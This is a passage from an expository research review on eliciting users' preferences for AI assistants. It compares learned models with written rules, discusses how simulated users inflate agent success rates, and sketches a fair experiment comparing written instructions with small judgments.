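Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When the researchers replaced the person with a fixed rule, the session models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

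Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so people appeared to resemble themselves only slightly more than they resembled other people. This comparison understates the difference, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

The participants had no stake in the outcome, so the owner of an inbox may be more consistent about their own mail. But the results suggest another way to read the finding by Cousins and colleagues that a weighted sum and a more flexible model of kidney choices performed almost equally well. The two models may both have been close to the highest accuracy possible, in which case the test could not have shown which one described people better.

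An assistant can estimate how accurate its predictions can get by showing the owner a few test messages again some days later, in a different order. It should then separately score the messages the owner judged the same way both times, because a wrong prediction about a message the owner wavers on may not be a real mistake.

### Letting people judge a system built from their answers

A project published in 2019 looked at more than match rates. The charity 412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Researchers asked its staff, donors, recipients and volunteers how an algorithm should decide where each donation goes. Each participant chose between two recipients 40 to 50 times, and a program fitted a weighted sum to the choices. In another session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, with points for factors such as poverty, travel time and how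 recently an organisation had received food.

Fifteen people then compared their two models, which the researchers labelled X and Y to hide their origins. Each person saw a graph of each model and the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with that person's answers to 50 new comparisons. Ten chose the model learned from their comparisons and five chose the rules they had written. If people had picked at random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about 30% of the time.

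For the 14 people with complete data, the learned models matched 83% of the new answers on average and the written rules matched 78%. But people did not always choose the model that matched them better. One man who worked for a recipient organisation chose his written rules, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%. He believed that policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case decisions, so he trusted neither his own comparisons nor a model built from them. His case shows that testing models on held-out answers can favour a different model from the one the person endorses after reflection.

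One staff member, by contrast, chose the model learned from her comparisons over her written rules. The comparisons had made her think about daily operations, such as travel time, while her rules gave more weight to income and poverty. She liked how the rules pushed her beyond operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A researcher would have had trouble saying whether her reflective ideals or her working judgment reflected her real preference.

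The project doesn't show that small judgments beat written rules. Many people had answered a new set of comparisons after writing their rules, so the model learned from their comparisons was also their most recent one. Writing rules had improved the small judgments. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter and tried to apply this in the next set of comparisons. People also judged graphs and sample decisions, not the deliveries that would have followed.

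Newer studies let people see more of the finished result. In the social media feed study by Popowski and colleagues, participants compared actual posts. In the study of comment filters, participants examined how each finished filter treated their 100 test comments, then ranked the three methods for real use. No method was a clear favourite, even though prompts had produced the best filters. Labelling was the least frustrating method and suited people who knew what they disliked but couldn't define it. People with a definite rule in mind found labelling tedious, and one objected to having to "keep creating 50 small decisions" instead of saying what they wanted.

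### Simulated users make the test easier

Many of the experiments on asking questions, including those on CAPE, REVOIR, CLARITI and PlanPool, relied on simulated users. This makes it easy to run thousands of conversations, but a simulated user normally has the full specification, answers completely and doesn't get tired. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, make a similar point about evaluations that use a reference solution to answer questions, as one TiCoder experiment did. The solution settles questions that a real user might find ambiguous or hard to answer.

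Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people. They took a standard test of customer-service agents, in which a simulated customer asks to change a flight or return a purchase, and had 451 people play the customer instead. The 165 tasks and the agent, GPT-5.2, stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose language models among the 31 simulators.

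The simulators were easier to serve than real customers. A real customer might open by asking for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulator tended to give the full name, email address, order number and date at once. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong. Ask2Decide's simulated operator was also easier to deal with than people were. When replying to a wrong plan, it left out the fact needed to correct the plan 7% of the time, compared with 43% for people.

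Even this comparison probably understates the problem for elicitation, because the participants were playing a role and had written instructions that specified what they wanted. The conversation would have been harder for both the person and the agent if the person had only a half-formed idea of what they wanted.

In the same study, people's judgments often disagreed with the test's official check, which passes a conversation only if the agent left the company's database in exactly the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the satisfied customers may have been mistaken about what the agent had done. In other cases the check was probably too strict, because it accepts only one outcome even where another would have served the customer. GPT-5.1 could not replace people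 as a judge, because it rated the agent as much more human than they did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

Making simulators more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which training a simulator on real conversations substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance. But a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. In the customer-service study, the agent succeeded less often with four specialised simulators than with real people, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

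*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result, using 909 conversations between people and AI models in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments. This is compatible with the customer-service results, because a simulator can inflate every assistant's score and still rank them roughly correctly.

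If one way of asking questions beats another by a wide margin with simulated users, it will often do better with people too. The simulated success rates are probably too high, though, and small differences between methods may not appear with people. Simulations are least informative about tiredness, changes of mind and half-formed wishes, because simulated users usually have none of these.

### What a fair comparison would look like

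An experiment could compare a written specification with small judgments on the same people. For the inbox, it might run as follows:

1. Each owner spends 15 minutes writing instructions and, a week later, 15 minutes answering narrow questions. Half of them do the two in the opposite order, because either method can teach people what they want.
2. The same language model turns the instructions and the answers into two archiving rules, and both rules sort the same real mail.
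3. The owner sees the two results as A and B, in random order, without knowing which method produced which. The display includes the messages on which the results differ, so that a missing contract is as visible as leftover clutter.
4. The owner picks A, B or neither. A month later, after using both for a while, they choose again.

The time limit should include time spent correcting a draft. Comparing both methods' results with a third, built only from what most owners want, would show whether either method was worth the effort. CAPE's experiments suggest the third result could be hard to beat.

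The experiment needs more people than most studies in this field have had. If 60% of owners with a preference favor one method, about 190 of them are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If 65% favor it, about 85 are enough.

Researchers can instead give participants someone else's wishes to carry out, then check each answer against those known wishes. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) had people act for another person whose values they knew, and compared choosing, rating and matching as ways to express those values. But participants in such a test don't have to work out what they themselves want, which is often the hard part.

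No published study appears to have run the full comparison. GATE gave every method equal time, but each person used only one. People in the feed study chose between two feeds without knowing which was which, but the feeds were an earlier and a later version, so nobody compared the interview with a second written description. The food charity study didn't tell participants how each of its two models was made, but they had written numerical scores, not a description in ordinary words.

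The study of comment filters came closest. Each person used every method for 15 minutes, in random order, and tested the filters on their own labels. But they knew which method had produced each filter when they gave their opinions. GPT-4 applied the prompts, while a much simpler program was trained on the labels. A language model given the labelled examples might have narrowed the gap. Everyone had also judged 100 comments before writing any prompts, which may have helped them write better ones.
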